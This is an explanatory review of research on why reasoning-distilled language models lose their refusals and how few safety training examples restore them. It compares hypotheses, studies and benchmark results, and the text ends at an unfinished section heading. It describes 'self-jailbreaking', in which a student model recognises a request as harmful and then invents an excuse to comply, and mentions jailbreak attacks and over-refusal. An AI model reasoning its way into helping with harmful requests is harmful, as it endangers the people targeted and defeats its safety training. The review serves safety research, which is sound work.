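# How Many Safety Examples Reasoning Distillation Needs, and What the Answer Says About Why Safety Is Lost

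## Reasoning distillation, safety examples and how their effect is measured

Reasoning distillation trains a language model (the student) to solve hard problems by imitating the written-out reasoning of a stronger model (the teacher). The method takes little compute and greatly improves the student's performance in mathematics, science and code. However, students that used to refuse harmful requests, such as one for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, often begin to answer them, even though nothing in the training data is harmful. One remedy is to train the student on some examples of harmful requests with safe replies. The number of examples needed matters in practice, and it is also evidence about why the refusals went away, because a student that has forgotten how to refuse should presumably need more examples than one that still knows how.

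### How a chat model becomes a reasoning model

The student usually starts as an ordinary chat model. A common choice in this research is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). It follows instructions but declines most plainly harmful ones. A reasoning model, before it answers, also writes a chain of thought, or trace, in which it tries approaches, checks results and backtracks.

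Supervised fine-tuning can instil that habit. It is further training on worked examples, each with a question *x*, a trace *t* and an answer *a*. Training nudges the parameters *θ* so that the student becomes more likely to produce that trace and that answer when the question comes up. For *N* examples the quantity to minimise is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(t_i, a_i \mid x_i)$$

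In distillation, the teacher generates both *t* and *a*. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model processes and generates. Under this formula, a trace of 8,000 tokens contributes 8,000 terms, while a one-line refusal contributes a few dozen.

The s1 models show how little data reasoning distillation can take. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) gathered 59,029 questions, about half of them maths problems from websites. They dropped badly formatted questions and those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring questions that call for long traces. Google's Gemini wrote the first set of traces. A week after the release, the group had DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, write new traces for the same questions, and trained s1.1 on them.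 On the model card, published as simplescaling, the developers attribute s1.1's better reasoning to the R1 traces. An automatic grader accepted only 63.0% of R1's solutions, but the group kept the wrong ones because it cared more about the process.

Training went through the 1,000 examples five times in batches of 16, for a total of 315 parameter updates. The loss covered the reasoning traces and answers but not the questions. Training the 32-billion-parameter version of s1 took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. Its successor, s1.1-32B, solved 56.7% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, compared with 26.7% for the Qwen model it started from. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model already learned to reason in pretraining and that the thousand examples only activate this ability.

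Much of the safety work uses the smaller s1.1-7B, which *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on the same kind of data, about 1,000 reasoning examples.

### What the student loses

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 94.6% of the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and s1.1-7B to 38.0%. Training on a thousand harmless examples had made the model comply with most of these requests.

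| Test | Items | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | s1.1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, safe answers | 313 | 94.6% | 38.0% |
| JBB-Behaviors, safe answers | 100 | 97.0% | 28.0% |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 250 | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| BeaverTails, harmful answers | 1,000 | 18.6% | 55.1% |
| MATH500, correct | 500 | 19.2% | 81.4% |
| GSM8K, correct | 1,319 | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| GPQA Diamond, correct | 198 | 23.7% | 39.9% |
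| MMLU-Pro, correct | 12,032 | 57.4% | 28.7% |

The safety losses vary by benchmark. The chat model already did badly on WildJailbreak, whose requests are worded to get past refusals, so it had less safety to lose in distillation. On BeaverTails, which Xie and colleagues scored with a different classifier, harmful answers tripled.

The reasoning scores in the table need more care to interpret. The chat model's 19.2% on MATH500 is strangely low. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports 65.2% for a Qwen2.5 Instruct model of the same size on a test of the same name and length, so a good part of the apparent gain in maths probably comes from how Xie and colleagues ran or scored the test. The halved score on MMLU-Pro, an exam across 14 disciplines, may also be partly an artefact. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, and a student that has learned to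 write long traces can hit that limit before it answers.

The loss also appears in a larger model from another family. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distill R1 into Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the distilled model less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four of its tests. The share of safe answers fell from 52.9% to 46.0% on requests that break company policies or government regulations, and from 70.4% to 43.2% on requests to misuse a code interpreter. The distilled model did better on some subjects, including hate and toxicity, where it beat Llama by 11 points.

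### Safety examples and two ways of adding them

A safety reasoning example has the same three parts as an s1.1 example. The question is a harmful request, the trace is reasoning about that request, and the answer is a refusal or some other safe reply. Wang and colleagues built STAR-1, a set of 1,000 such examples. Yong and Bach later used it, as did Xie and colleagues.

To build STAR-1, Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, sorted these into eight categories of harm. For instance, it put a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details under privacy. DeepSeek-R1 then received each request with a written safety policy for its category, and produced a trace that reasons about the policy and an answer. GPT-4o graded the results on whether the trace and answer were safe, whether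 the trace applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and led to the answer. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. To get down to 1,000, Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed examples from the sources and categories that had the most. STAR-1's safety traces therefore have the same teacher as s1.1's maths traces, DeepSeek-R1.

A direct refusal example is much cruder. It pairs a harmful request with a refusal and has either a short, fixed trace or no trace in place of the deliberation. Xie and colleagues use 1,000 such examples from an earlier dataset, DirectRefusal, alongside STAR-1.

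Joint mixing adds the safety examples to the distillation set, so the chat model learns reasoning and refusal in one run. Yong and Bach use this method. Later repair fine-tunes a finished reasoning model on safety examples, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues.

### Measuring refusals

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers use the term even for plain requests with no attack in them. The safety rate counts the other way round. If *s* is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, then over *N* requests

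$$\text{safety rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i, \qquad \text{ASR} = 1 - \text{safety rate}$$

The second equation holds only if the same judge decides both. In practice the judge is another language model, and the choice of model and the boundary between safe and harmful vary across studies.

The results for s1.1-7B on StrongREJECT show how much this can matter. Yong and Bach report an attack success rate of 80.2%, while Xie and colleagues report that 38.0% of the same model's answers were safe, and so 62.0% were unsafe. On 313 requests, the difference is about 57 answers.

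Yong and Bach had GPT-5 rate each answer from 1 to 5 by how much its content would help with the harmful request, and counted anything above 1 as harmful. Even a mostly unhelpful answer gets a 2 if it contains one non-trivial detail. Xie and colleagues used Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe, and checked by hand for its known false alarms. Yong and Bach's strict threshold probably accounts for much of the gap, but the set-ups differ in other ways. Yong and Bach fixed the trace at 500 tokens and used the sampling settings that the models' developers recommend, while Xie and colleagues always took the most probable next token.

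The two studies nearly agree on the chat model, with an ASR below 5% in one and 5.4% unsafe in the other. This fits the threshold reading, because a flat refusal looks safe to any judge and the disagreements are about half-helpful answers. It also means that the size of the measured loss depends on the judge. Yong and Bach find a loss of more than 75 points, while Xie and colleagues find 57. Safety levels can therefore be compared within a study but not across studies, so an ASR of 10% in one paper and a safety rate of 85% in another do not show which model is safer.

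The measured ASR also varies by chance. With 313 requests, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2.4 points either way for an ASR of 5%, and more than 5 points for an ASR of 40%.

A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so a low ASR means little without a check on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. Llama 3.3 complied fully with 96.8% of the prompts and its distilled version with 94.8%, so that student was less safe and slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Xie and colleagues report the share of prompts that a model does not over-refuse, and s1.1-7B scored 100%.

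Reasoning accuracy is the share of problems that a model gets right, generally on a single attempt. The safety tax is the reasoning accuracy that a model loses from training on safety data. A small safety tax is hard to measure. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 points. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores can change noticeably between runs of the same model with the same random seed, because tiny numerical differences grow over a long trace. Token limits also differ between studies. Yong and Bach allow 8,000 tokens for the trace alone, while Xie and colleagues allow 5,000 for the trace and answer together.

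### Units of dose

Dose means the amount of safety data that researchers add, and its simplest unit is the number of examples. For joint mixing, the share of the training set is also useful. Adding 50 safety examples to 1,000 reasoning examples gives a share of 50/1,050, or 4.8%. Yong and Bach describe 50 examples as 5%, meaning 5% of STAR-1. The two percentages are close only because STAR-1 and the s1.1 set happen to be the same size.

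The share of tokens can be far smaller. If there are *n* safety examples with an average length of *ℓ* tokens, and *m* reasoning examples with an average length of *k*, the safety share is

$$\frac{n\ell}{n\ell + mk}$$

The original s1 set, with Gemini's traces, has 4.7 million tokens, or 4,700 per example. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that R1 wrote longer traces for the same questions. *SuCo* (2026), a paper on shortening chains of thought, includes 395 examples from the s1.1 set, whose traces average about 8,000 tokens in maths and 8,600 in science. If those are typical, the whole set has about 8 million tokens. If a safety example has 1,000 tokens, fifty of them have 50,000, or about 0.6% of the total. That is an eighth of their share by count, and the two shares would be equal only if safety traces were as long as the maths traces. The training loss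 is summed over tokens, so the 0.6% figure may be the better guide to how much of the training signal concerns safety.

The dose of safety examples can also be measured in updates. With the s1 settings, 1,050 examples in batches of 16 take 66 updates per pass and 330 over five passes. If the order is random, a little over half of those batches contain at least one safety example, nearly always among a dozen or more reasoning examples. In later repair, every example is a safety example, so their share of the data is not a useful measure of dose. Wang and colleagues train on their 1,000 examples for five passes in batches of 128, which takes about 40 updates, all on safety examples. In batches of 16, the same data would take about 315. Updates also differ in size, because the learning rate sets how far each one moves the parameters. Xie and colleagues use a learning rate five times that of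 Wang and colleagues in most of their experiments.

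## The explanations of safety loss and what each predicts about dose

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a student stops refusing after it trains on mathematics. Each has implications for how many safety examples the student needs, how high refusal can climb, whether refusal extends to kinds of harm the examples leave out, whether the examples' content matters, and how much they reduce reasoning ability. The papers rarely state these implications, so most of the predictions below are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

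### A curve for dose and refusal

Let *R(n)* be the refusal rate on harmful requests after *n* safety examples. A simple curve for it is

$$R(n) = R_0 + (R_{max} - R_0)\left(1 - e^{-n/k}\right)$$

*R*₀ is the student's refusal rate with no added examples, *R*max is the ceiling, and *k* is the number of examples needed to raise the rate about 63% of the way from *R*₀ to *R*max. After 3*k* examples, the rate has risen about 95% of the way.

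Take some invented numbers, with *R*₀ at 20% and *R*max at 98%. If *k* is 10, then 50 examples bring refusal to about 97%. If *k* is 300, the same 50 examples bring it only to about 32%. Solving for *n* gives the dose that reaches a target *R\**:

$$n = k \ln\frac{R_{max} - R_0}{R_{max} - R^*}$$

With the same invented numbers, 90% refusal takes about 23 examples in one case and 683 in the other.

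The curve is a convenient simplification, and real refusal rates might instead stay flat up to some threshold and then jump. The value of *k* depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and the rest of the training data, as well as on the student. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, give an example from before reasoning distillation. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with helpful replies, and mixed in refusals. With no refusals in the mix, 31.8% of the answers to harmful requests got the worst harm rating. With 250, 500 and 1,000 refusals, the figures were 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%. The smallest dose gave nearly all the benefit, so *k* was well under 250, but the model never got back to its original safety. In another run, they trained the model on ten examples designed to make it obey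 every instruction, and adding ten refusals cut the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. The two values of *k* are not comparable, because the model was trained for ten passes through the data in that run and only one in the Alpaca run.

### Forgetting

According to the forgetting explanation, the updates that teach the student mathematics overwrite what it had learned about refusing. Qi and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning data made both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat less safe, and they suggested forgetting as one possible cause and a tension between being helpful and being harmless as the other. Yong and Bach attribute the forgetting explanation to earlier work, including *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023).

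That paper is an awkward source for the claim, because *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that a different prompt can restore a lost capability. A prompt can restore only what the parameters still hold. The trouble is partly that "forgetting" can mean losing a behaviour or losing the knowledge behind it, and the forgetting explanation differs from its rivals only if it means losing the knowledge.

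The two losses can happen at very different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sentences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped generating sentences with the missing rules, but they still represented each missing rule and its surviving equivalent as the same thing internally. Those representations decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. The time until the behaviour disappeared was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until the representations decayed was inversely proportional to its square.

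A toy grammar is very different from refusals, but if something similar holds, s1.1's 315 updates look more like the fast stage, while DeepSeek's distillation on 800,000 examples involves much more training in which real erasure could occur. The right explanation could then differ between student models.

If the safety knowledge is gone, safety examples have to rebuild it, so the dose should be about as large as for a student that never had safety training. With enough data, safety could return to its earlier level, but recovery should be uneven. Examples about fraud would restore refusals about fraud but do less for refusals about weapons, so the added data would need to cover many kinds of harm. If the examples were added in a later repair stage, a large dose would also mean many updates without any mathematics, which could erode the new reasoning.

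Qi and colleagues did find that safety losses varied across categories of harm. The losses were largest for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with all the harmless datasets. They suspect that the original safety training, or the pretraining text, covered some categories less well than others. Weakly learned safety behavior would be easy to erase but also easy to suppress, so the pattern does little to distinguish the two explanations.

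### Suppression

Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *R1-ACT* that reasoning models have enough safety knowledge but fail to activate it while they reason. When given 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, DeepSeek's distilled students told them apart about as well as ordinary chat models did. The researchers then added an instruction before each request, telling the model to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. Compliance on StrongREJECT fell from 74.4% to 50.8% for the 7-billion-parameter student and from 75.7% to 49.2% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

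No parameters changed between those two measurements, so the knowledge behind the extra refusals must have survived distillation. But both students still complied with about half of the requests, so partial erasure or some other cause could also be involved. In et al. attribute the safety loss to the structure of the traces, which typically go from understanding the problem straight to solving it, with no step for judging whether to solve it.

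In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that the student can still reason about safety, but that its tendency to follow instructions masks this ability. Xie and colleagues likewise suggest that very small repair doses work by activating latent knowledge.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) give the most general version in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They describe performance on a task as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that encourage total obedience, and its safety score on the AdvBench set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Then they trained it on ten harmful instructions paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99%. But only ten examples had done the damage, and the effect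 of a thousand long reasoning traces may be harder to undo.

Suppression implies that *k* is small and that the repair spreads widely, because a few examples should be enough to restore the use of what the model already knows about many kinds of harm. It also implies that the repaired student will be at most about as safe as the original chat model. That model was already weak on WildJailbreak, so a repaired student that scores far above it there has learned something new. With so few examples, the student should lose little reasoning ability.

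Proponents of the suppression explanation disagree about what the safety examples need to contain. If any reminder is enough, a crude refusal should work as well as a careful one. In and colleagues expect examples with an explicit harm check to work better. They point to SafeChain, a training set of R1's own responses that a classifier had judged safe. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on it still complied with 68.4% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. They think SafeChain filters the content of the reasoning traces without changing their structure.

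### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach describe a more specific failure, in which the student identifies a request as harmful in its reasoning and then generates an excuse to help. For example, when asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, a student may reason that the user could be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggests it. Other excuses are that the question is hypothetical, educational or for a story.

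They contrast this with forgetting because the student can still identify harmful requests. Its trace usually notes the harm, and when asked directly it labels nearly all StrongREJECT requests unsafe. They also use self-jailbreaking to explain an earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues, the developers of SafeChain, that reasoning models become much safer when forced to skip the trace, since the excuse would appear there. But a prompt without a trace also looks less like the distillation data, so the result fits other forms of suppression too.

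If safety examples only stopped the excuses a model makes when it self-jailbreaks, there would be a limit to how far they could lower the ASR. Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in 20% to 60% of harmful answers, depending on the model. Suppose a student has an ASR of 80% and self-jailbreaking lies behind 60% of its harmful answers. Removing those answers would still leave an ASR of 32%. If safety examples push the ASR far below that, they must be doing more than stopping excuses. Yong and Bach say that other mechanisms may account for the remaining failures.

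The dose could be small, because the same few excuses turn up across topics, and the benefit should spread wherever they do. Content should matter a great deal, because the student needs to learn to consider the innocent reading and reject it, which a direct refusal doesn't teach. But a direct refusal might teach the student to end its trace before it produces the excuse, which weakens this prediction. Reasoning ability should suffer little, unless the student also becomes less likely to use the "maybe" and "wait" that help it with mathematics.

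### Coverage

The coverage explanation attributes safety loss to the lack of refusals in the training set. Every example in a typical distillation set pairs a request with an attempt to fulfil it, so the student can lower its loss by becoming more inclined to solve whatever it receives. This explanation has no obvious proponent, though Qi and colleagues come close when they write that training on a "utility-oriented dataset" may steer a model away from harmlessness.

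Palit and colleagues show how such a one-sided set could affect unrelated behaviour. They trained a small model on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people. When the new answers overlapped with those of both groups, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When they overlapped only with B's, recall of A collapsed. In a simplified model of this process, the internal state *h* of an old fact *a* moves during fine-tuning according to

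$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

Here *α* is how much the internal inputs for different facts have in common, and *δ̄* is the average error signal from the new facts. If all the new answers lie in one region of the vocabulary, their errors add up and push every old fact in the same direction, whereas errors from answers that are spread out mostly cancel.

By analogy, worked solutions would be one region and refusals another, and a distillation set with only solutions would push every request towards a solution. Palit and colleagues did not study refusals, so this analogy only illustrates how coverage might work. The collapse they observed also hid the facts of A without erasing them. Poor coverage in the training data can therefore cause suppression in the trained student. The "masking" that Lee and colleagues describe fits both explanations.

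Coverage predicts a small *k*, because a few refusals would break the pattern. This should be clearest in joint mixing, where the student sees both kinds of reply in one run and has to learn when each applies. The ceiling should be high and the spread wide. The examples must contain refusals, but the reasoning that leads to them should hardly matter. A student with no harmless counterexamples may refuse too much. In joint mixing, reasoning ability should barely fall, since all the mathematics stays in the training set.

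### Trade-off

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on each of two sets of safety examples. GPQA scores fell in all six cases, and harmful answers became rarer in five. They conclude that when safety training follows reasoning training, "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety.

They also noticed that the better reasoners were more harmful to begin with. All three models descend from the same Qwen chat model:

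| Model before safety training | GPQA, correct | BeaverTails, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled student | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 60.4% |

The ordering is perfect, but it covers only four models, and the students also differ in their training data. A training run that changes the model more could raise both numbers even if the abilities do not compete.

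The narrow claim is that repairing safety later damages reasoning. That could be true simply because safety training overwrites mathematical skill, and it would not explain why safety was lost in the first place. The broad claim, that reasoning and safety compete however the student acquires them, does explain the original loss.

Under the broad claim, refusal should return gradually, and each gain should reduce accuracy somewhat. The highest achievable refusal rate would depend on how much reasoning ability the developer will give up. For a given level of refusal, joint mixing should lose at least as much accuracy as later repair, and better-written examples should not reduce the loss. The claim predicts little about spread. It is easy to test, because a student that regains its refusals and keeps its mathematical ability would be strong evidence against it. That result would still be consistent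 with the narrow claim if the student came from joint mixing.

### Why a small dose does not prove that knowledge survived

A small *k* is consistent with suppression, self-jailbreaking and coverage, but also with refusal simply being easy to learn. Refusals resemble one another, and pretraining on much of the internet teaches a model what theft and poison are even if nobody has trained it to refuse. Fifty examples might therefore be enough to teach refusal for the first time. Qi and colleagues mention work by Bianchi and colleagues in which safety examples improved the original Llama, which had no prior safety training.

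Zheng and colleagues got around this problem for facts. They taught a model about a group of invented people and then fine-tuned it on a second group. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained it on questions about half of the first group, and it scored at least 96% on the other half. The model couldn't have worked out one person's birthday from another's, so it must have kept the answers through the fine-tuning.

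Refusals do not support this inference, because a student that learns to refuse a request for poison can generalise to refusing a request for a bomb. Testing on new requests guards against memorised prompts, but a student could pass such a test either by recovering earlier knowledge or by learning a new rule that generalises well.

Comparing the dose needed to relearn refusal with the dose needed to learn it first would tell them apart. One could take two students from the same pretrained model, give only one of them safety training, put both through the same reasoning distillation, and then add the same safety examples in the same steps. If *k* were 10 for both (another invented number), the small dose would be no evidence of surviving knowledge. If *k* were 10 for the safety-trained student and 300 for the other, something useful would have survived from the safety training.

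The comparison needs care because the student with earlier safety training may still refuse more at the start. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem for facts that a model has learned and partly forgotten. It estimates how much faster the model relearns them than a control, after adjusting for the difference in starting level. The advantage was positive in every fit, but the adjustment covers only the leftover behaviour that the tests could measure.

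Fast recovery can also mislead when the model does badly on other tasks. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares models that underwent unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular data, with models retrained without that data. Given five of the removed samples, models from two unlearning methods reached 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than the retrained models did. Another method, SCRUB, also allowed quick recovery, but accuracy on material the model should have kept was 0%. A student that relearns refusal from five examples but now refuses everything, or can no longer do mathematics, would be a similar case.

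Fast relearning is also better evidence than slow relearning about whether the student kept its safety knowledge. Distillation trains the student to comply, and safety training has to reverse this, so the student could need as many examples as a model that never had safety training, even if all its safety knowledge is intact.

### A placebo dose

Another control would replace the safety examples with harmless examples unrelated to mathematics, such as requests for a recipe or a cover letter, each with a helpful answer. Some of the recovered refusals might come simply from training the student further, whatever the examples contain.

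Earlier studies have found similar recoveries. Zheng and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model's accuracy on an old task could drop to zero and then rebound while it trained on different tasks. In the biography experiment by Palit and colleagues, recall of A partly returned with no further training on A. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless data can restore material that unlearning had suppressed, and that similar sentence structure contributes more to this than a shared topic. In one setting, data with similar syntax restored the missing keywords after a few updates, while data on the same topic restored nothing even after many.

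A fair placebo should therefore use traces of the same style and length as the safety examples. STAR-1's examples average 359 tokens by In and colleagues' count, far fewer than a typical mathematics trace has. The number of updates and the learning rate should match too. If the placebo restored refusal as well as the safety examples did, the safety content of those examples could not be what restored it.

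The explanations predict different results for the placebo. Forgetting and coverage predict that it will not restore safety, because it neither teaches what is harmful nor contains a refusal. Suppression allows some recovery if the new examples weaken the habits that suppress refusal. Self-jailbreaking also allows some recovery if shorter traces leave the model less room to make excuses for complying. The broad trade-off claim predicts that a placebo should restore refusals to the extent that it damages reasoning.

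| Prediction | Forgetting | Suppression | Self-jailbreaking | Coverage | Trade-off (broad claim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | About the same as for first learning | Small, and below first learning | Small, if traces reject the excuses | Small, even if no knowledge survived | Gradual return |
| Ceiling | High, with enough data | About the chat model's level | Limited by harmful answers without excuses | High | Depends on how much reasoning is given up |
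| Spread to other harms | Patchy | Wide | Wide, where the same excuses recur | Wide, with a risk of over-refusal | No clear prediction |
| Content of examples | Must cover many harms | Minor, or a harm check helps | Traces must reject excuses | Must include refusals; reasoning matters little | Does not lower the price |
| Cost in reasoning | Grows with a large dose in later repair | Small | Small | Near zero in joint mixing | Rises with every gain in refusal |
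| Placebo dose | No recovery | Some recovery possible | Some, if traces get shorter | No recovery | Some, if reasoning gets worse |

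## Experiments that put safety examples into the distillation set

Yong and Bach ran the most direct test of joint mixing. In four separate runs, they added a random 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of STAR-1 to the 1,000 reasoning examples behind s1.1 and retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from scratch with the published s1 settings. They changed the safety examples only by replacing the markers around each trace with the ones s1.1 uses.

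| Safety examples added | Share of examples | Estimated share of tokens | Updates over five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 315 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 0.2% | 330 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.4% | 345 |
| 250 | 20.0% | 1.1% | 395 |
| 500 | 33.3% | 2.2% | 470 |

The token shares assume 359 tokens per STAR-1 example, the average that In and colleagues counted, and 8,000 per s1.1 example. On those assumptions, even the largest set of safety examples is a small part of the student's training text, and the smallest makes up about one token in 450.

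### The result at 50 examples

With 50 safety examples in the distillation set, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT's 313 requests was 4.9%, compared with 80.2% for s1.1-7B. The Qwen chat model's rate was below 5% before distillation, so the new student is roughly as safe as the original model on plain harmful requests.

Yong and Bach also tested the smallest dose, 50 safety examples, on Llama-3-8B, which they list among their safety-aligned models. Distillation on the s1 data alone gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 81.7%, and adding the 50 examples lowered it to 8.1%. The Qwen student showed no visible loss of accuracy on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond at any of the four doses, although tests of this size could easily miss a loss of a few points.

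They give exact figures only for the smallest dose, 50 examples, and plot the rest in a chart. Those 50 examples bring the ASR on StrongREJECT down to 4.9%, so another 450 can lower it by at most 4.9 points. The first 50 therefore account for at least 94% of any improvement the larger doses could have achieved.

The simple dose curve, *R(n)*, turns this into a bound on *k*, the number of examples that brings about 63% of the recovery. If every answer that isn't harmful counts as a refusal, *R*₀ is 19.8% and *R*(50) is 95.1%. The estimate of *k* is largest when the ceiling is 100%, so

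$$k \le \frac{50}{\ln(80.2/4.9)} \approx 18$$

For the Llama student, the same calculation gives a bound of about 22. If *k* were 18 for the Qwen student, ten safety examples would leave an ASR of about 46%, and 25 would leave about 20%. But the ASR could instead drop suddenly after five examples, or after forty. Yong and Bach tested nothing between 0 and 50, so the number of examples needed to restore refusal is still unknown. Finding it would take little training time, since even the 32-billion-parameter s1 took only 26 minutes to train.

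One likely reason that 0.2% of the tokens can have so much effect is that the mathematics examples hardly compete with them. No s1.1 example shows how to answer a request for a computer virus, so the student can learn one response to such requests and another to equations without much conflict. Tokens to which the student assigns a low probability also produce larger parameter updates, and the first words of a refusal may be such tokens for a student that is learning to solve everything.

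### Which explanations fit a small dose

The result is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the forgetting explanation. If distillation had erased what the student knew about refusing, 50 examples should have restored refusal for some kinds of harm but not others. The student gave only 15 harmful answers, which leaves little room for such gaps. StrongREJECT has six categories averaging about 52 requests each, so even if all 15 fell into one average-sized category, the student would still have answered about 70% of that category safely.

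This evidence is weaker than it looks. STAR-1 covers eight categories of harm, so a random sample of 50 would contain about six examples of each if the categories were equally large. The student had probably seen a few examples of every broad kind of harm in the test. The experiment therefore shows that refusal spreads to new requests, but it gives little evidence about whether refusal spreads to new kinds of harm. Refusal may also be easy to learn.

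The results fit the broad trade-off claim less well, because the lowest dose of safety examples restored almost all of the refusal and barely changed accuracy. The narrow claim is about repairing safety later, so this experiment doesn't test it.

Self-jailbreaking can't be the whole explanation either. Even if excuses caused 60% of s1.1-7B's harmful answers, the top of Yong and Bach's range, eliminating them would still leave an ASR of about 32%. The safety examples lowered it to 4.9%, so they must have prevented many harmful answers whose traces would have contained no excuse. Some traces that end in a refusal still contain an excuse, so the safety examples didn't eliminate excuses altogether.

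This leaves suppression and coverage as possible explanations, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The 50 examples may have reactivated knowledge that the student still had, or they may have kept it from learning that every request deserves a solution. In joint mixing, the refusals are present from the first pass, so the student may never have lost the behaviour, in which case the examples preserved it rather than restored it. Only later repair starts from a student that has definitely stopped refusing.

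### Attacks and disguised requests

Yong and Bach also tested the StrongREJECT requests with three known kinds of attack that do not appear in the safety examples. They ran a further test on WildJailbreak, which contains harmful requests disguised in many ways.

| ASR | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety examples | Llama-3-8B student | With 50 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests | 80.2% | 4.9% | 81.7% | 8.1% |
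| StrongREJECT, three attacks | 85.4–92.1% | 14.3–16.8% | 87.2–93.8% | 14.4–17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 19.7% | 94.1% | 24.6% |

The safety examples still help a great deal here, but attacks roughly triple the Qwen student's ASR, and disguised requests quadruple it. More examples of the same kind may not change this much. Yong and Bach report an ASR of 7.8% on StrongREJECT and 21.4% on WildJailbreak for a model trained on all of STAR-1. That model was trained on twenty times as many safety examples as the Llama student, but its ASR was just 0.3 points lower on StrongREJECT, which is one answer out of 313, and 3.2 points lower on WildJailbreak. They conclude that the training data needs disguised requests as well as plain ones.

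The comparison with the full set is hard to interpret because Yong and Bach don't state which student received all of STAR-1, or whether it did so during distillation or afterwards. The plateau is still plausible, because *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the paper that introduced WildJailbreak, found something similar for models that do not write traces. A model whose safety data consisted only of plain requests did best against plain harmful requests and improved only slightly against disguised ones. Fifty plain examples helped the s1.1 student far more against disguised requests, perhaps because they come with reasoning about a policy, but the students and tests differ too much to be sure.

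Such a plateau may occur because the examples only reactivate the chat model's old behaviour, in which case it should lie at about the chat model's level. Alternatively, the examples may teach a new habit of checking requests against a policy, which fails on disguised requests because none of the examples included one. The chat model's score on the same tests would help decide between these explanations, but Yong and Bach report it only for plain StrongREJECT requests.

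Xie and colleagues tested the chat model on WildJailbreak and found that 43.2% of its answers were unsafe, more than double the 19.7% for the student with 50 safety examples. Levels from different studies are not strictly comparable, but the difference in method seems to put the student at a disadvantage, because s1.1-7B had an ASR of 90.7% in Yong and Bach's test and only 51.2% unsafe answers in Xie and colleagues' test. So the student probably resists disguised requests better than the chat model did. Reactivating old behaviour can't explain that. Either the STAR-1 traces taught the student something new, or the student now refuses more requests of every kind.

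### RECAP and the height of the ceiling

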